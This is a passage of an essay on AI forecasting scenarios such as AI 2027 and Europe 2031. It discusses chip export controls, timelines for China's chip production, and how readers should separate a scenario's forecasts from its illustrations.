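How much the extra time matters depends on when the important events happen. The AI Futures Project thought in 2025 that mediocre enforcement would let China make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that strict controls on chips and equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, as in its scenario, the difference comes too late to matter. The group agreed that China would be in a strong position if the decisive years came in the 2030s. It acknowledged in early 2026 that it had since revised its timelines in both directions,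 so its estimate of how much a few years' delay matters should have changed too.

### Scenarios and predictions

Scenario writers can object that they never meant to give probabilities. They follow one path in detail so that readers can see how events might fit together, and any single path is unlikely. It would be unfair to call AI 2027 a failure because one of its assumptions turned out to be wrong.

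But parts of a scenario can be forecasts. Dean described his sections on chip production and distribution as informed forecasts that were relatively independent of the story, and the later sections as much more conditional on rapid AI progress, so readers know which numbers to check and which to treat as illustration. Europe 2031 has two endings, in which Europe has about 5% or 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, depending on its policies. It doesn't give the odds of either, but it calls the 5% ending the default, so many readers will take that as the prediction.

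Scenario authors could prevent some of this without giving up the story. They could list the refusals the plot depends on, such as a licensing office never relenting, and say which ones would change the ending if reversed.
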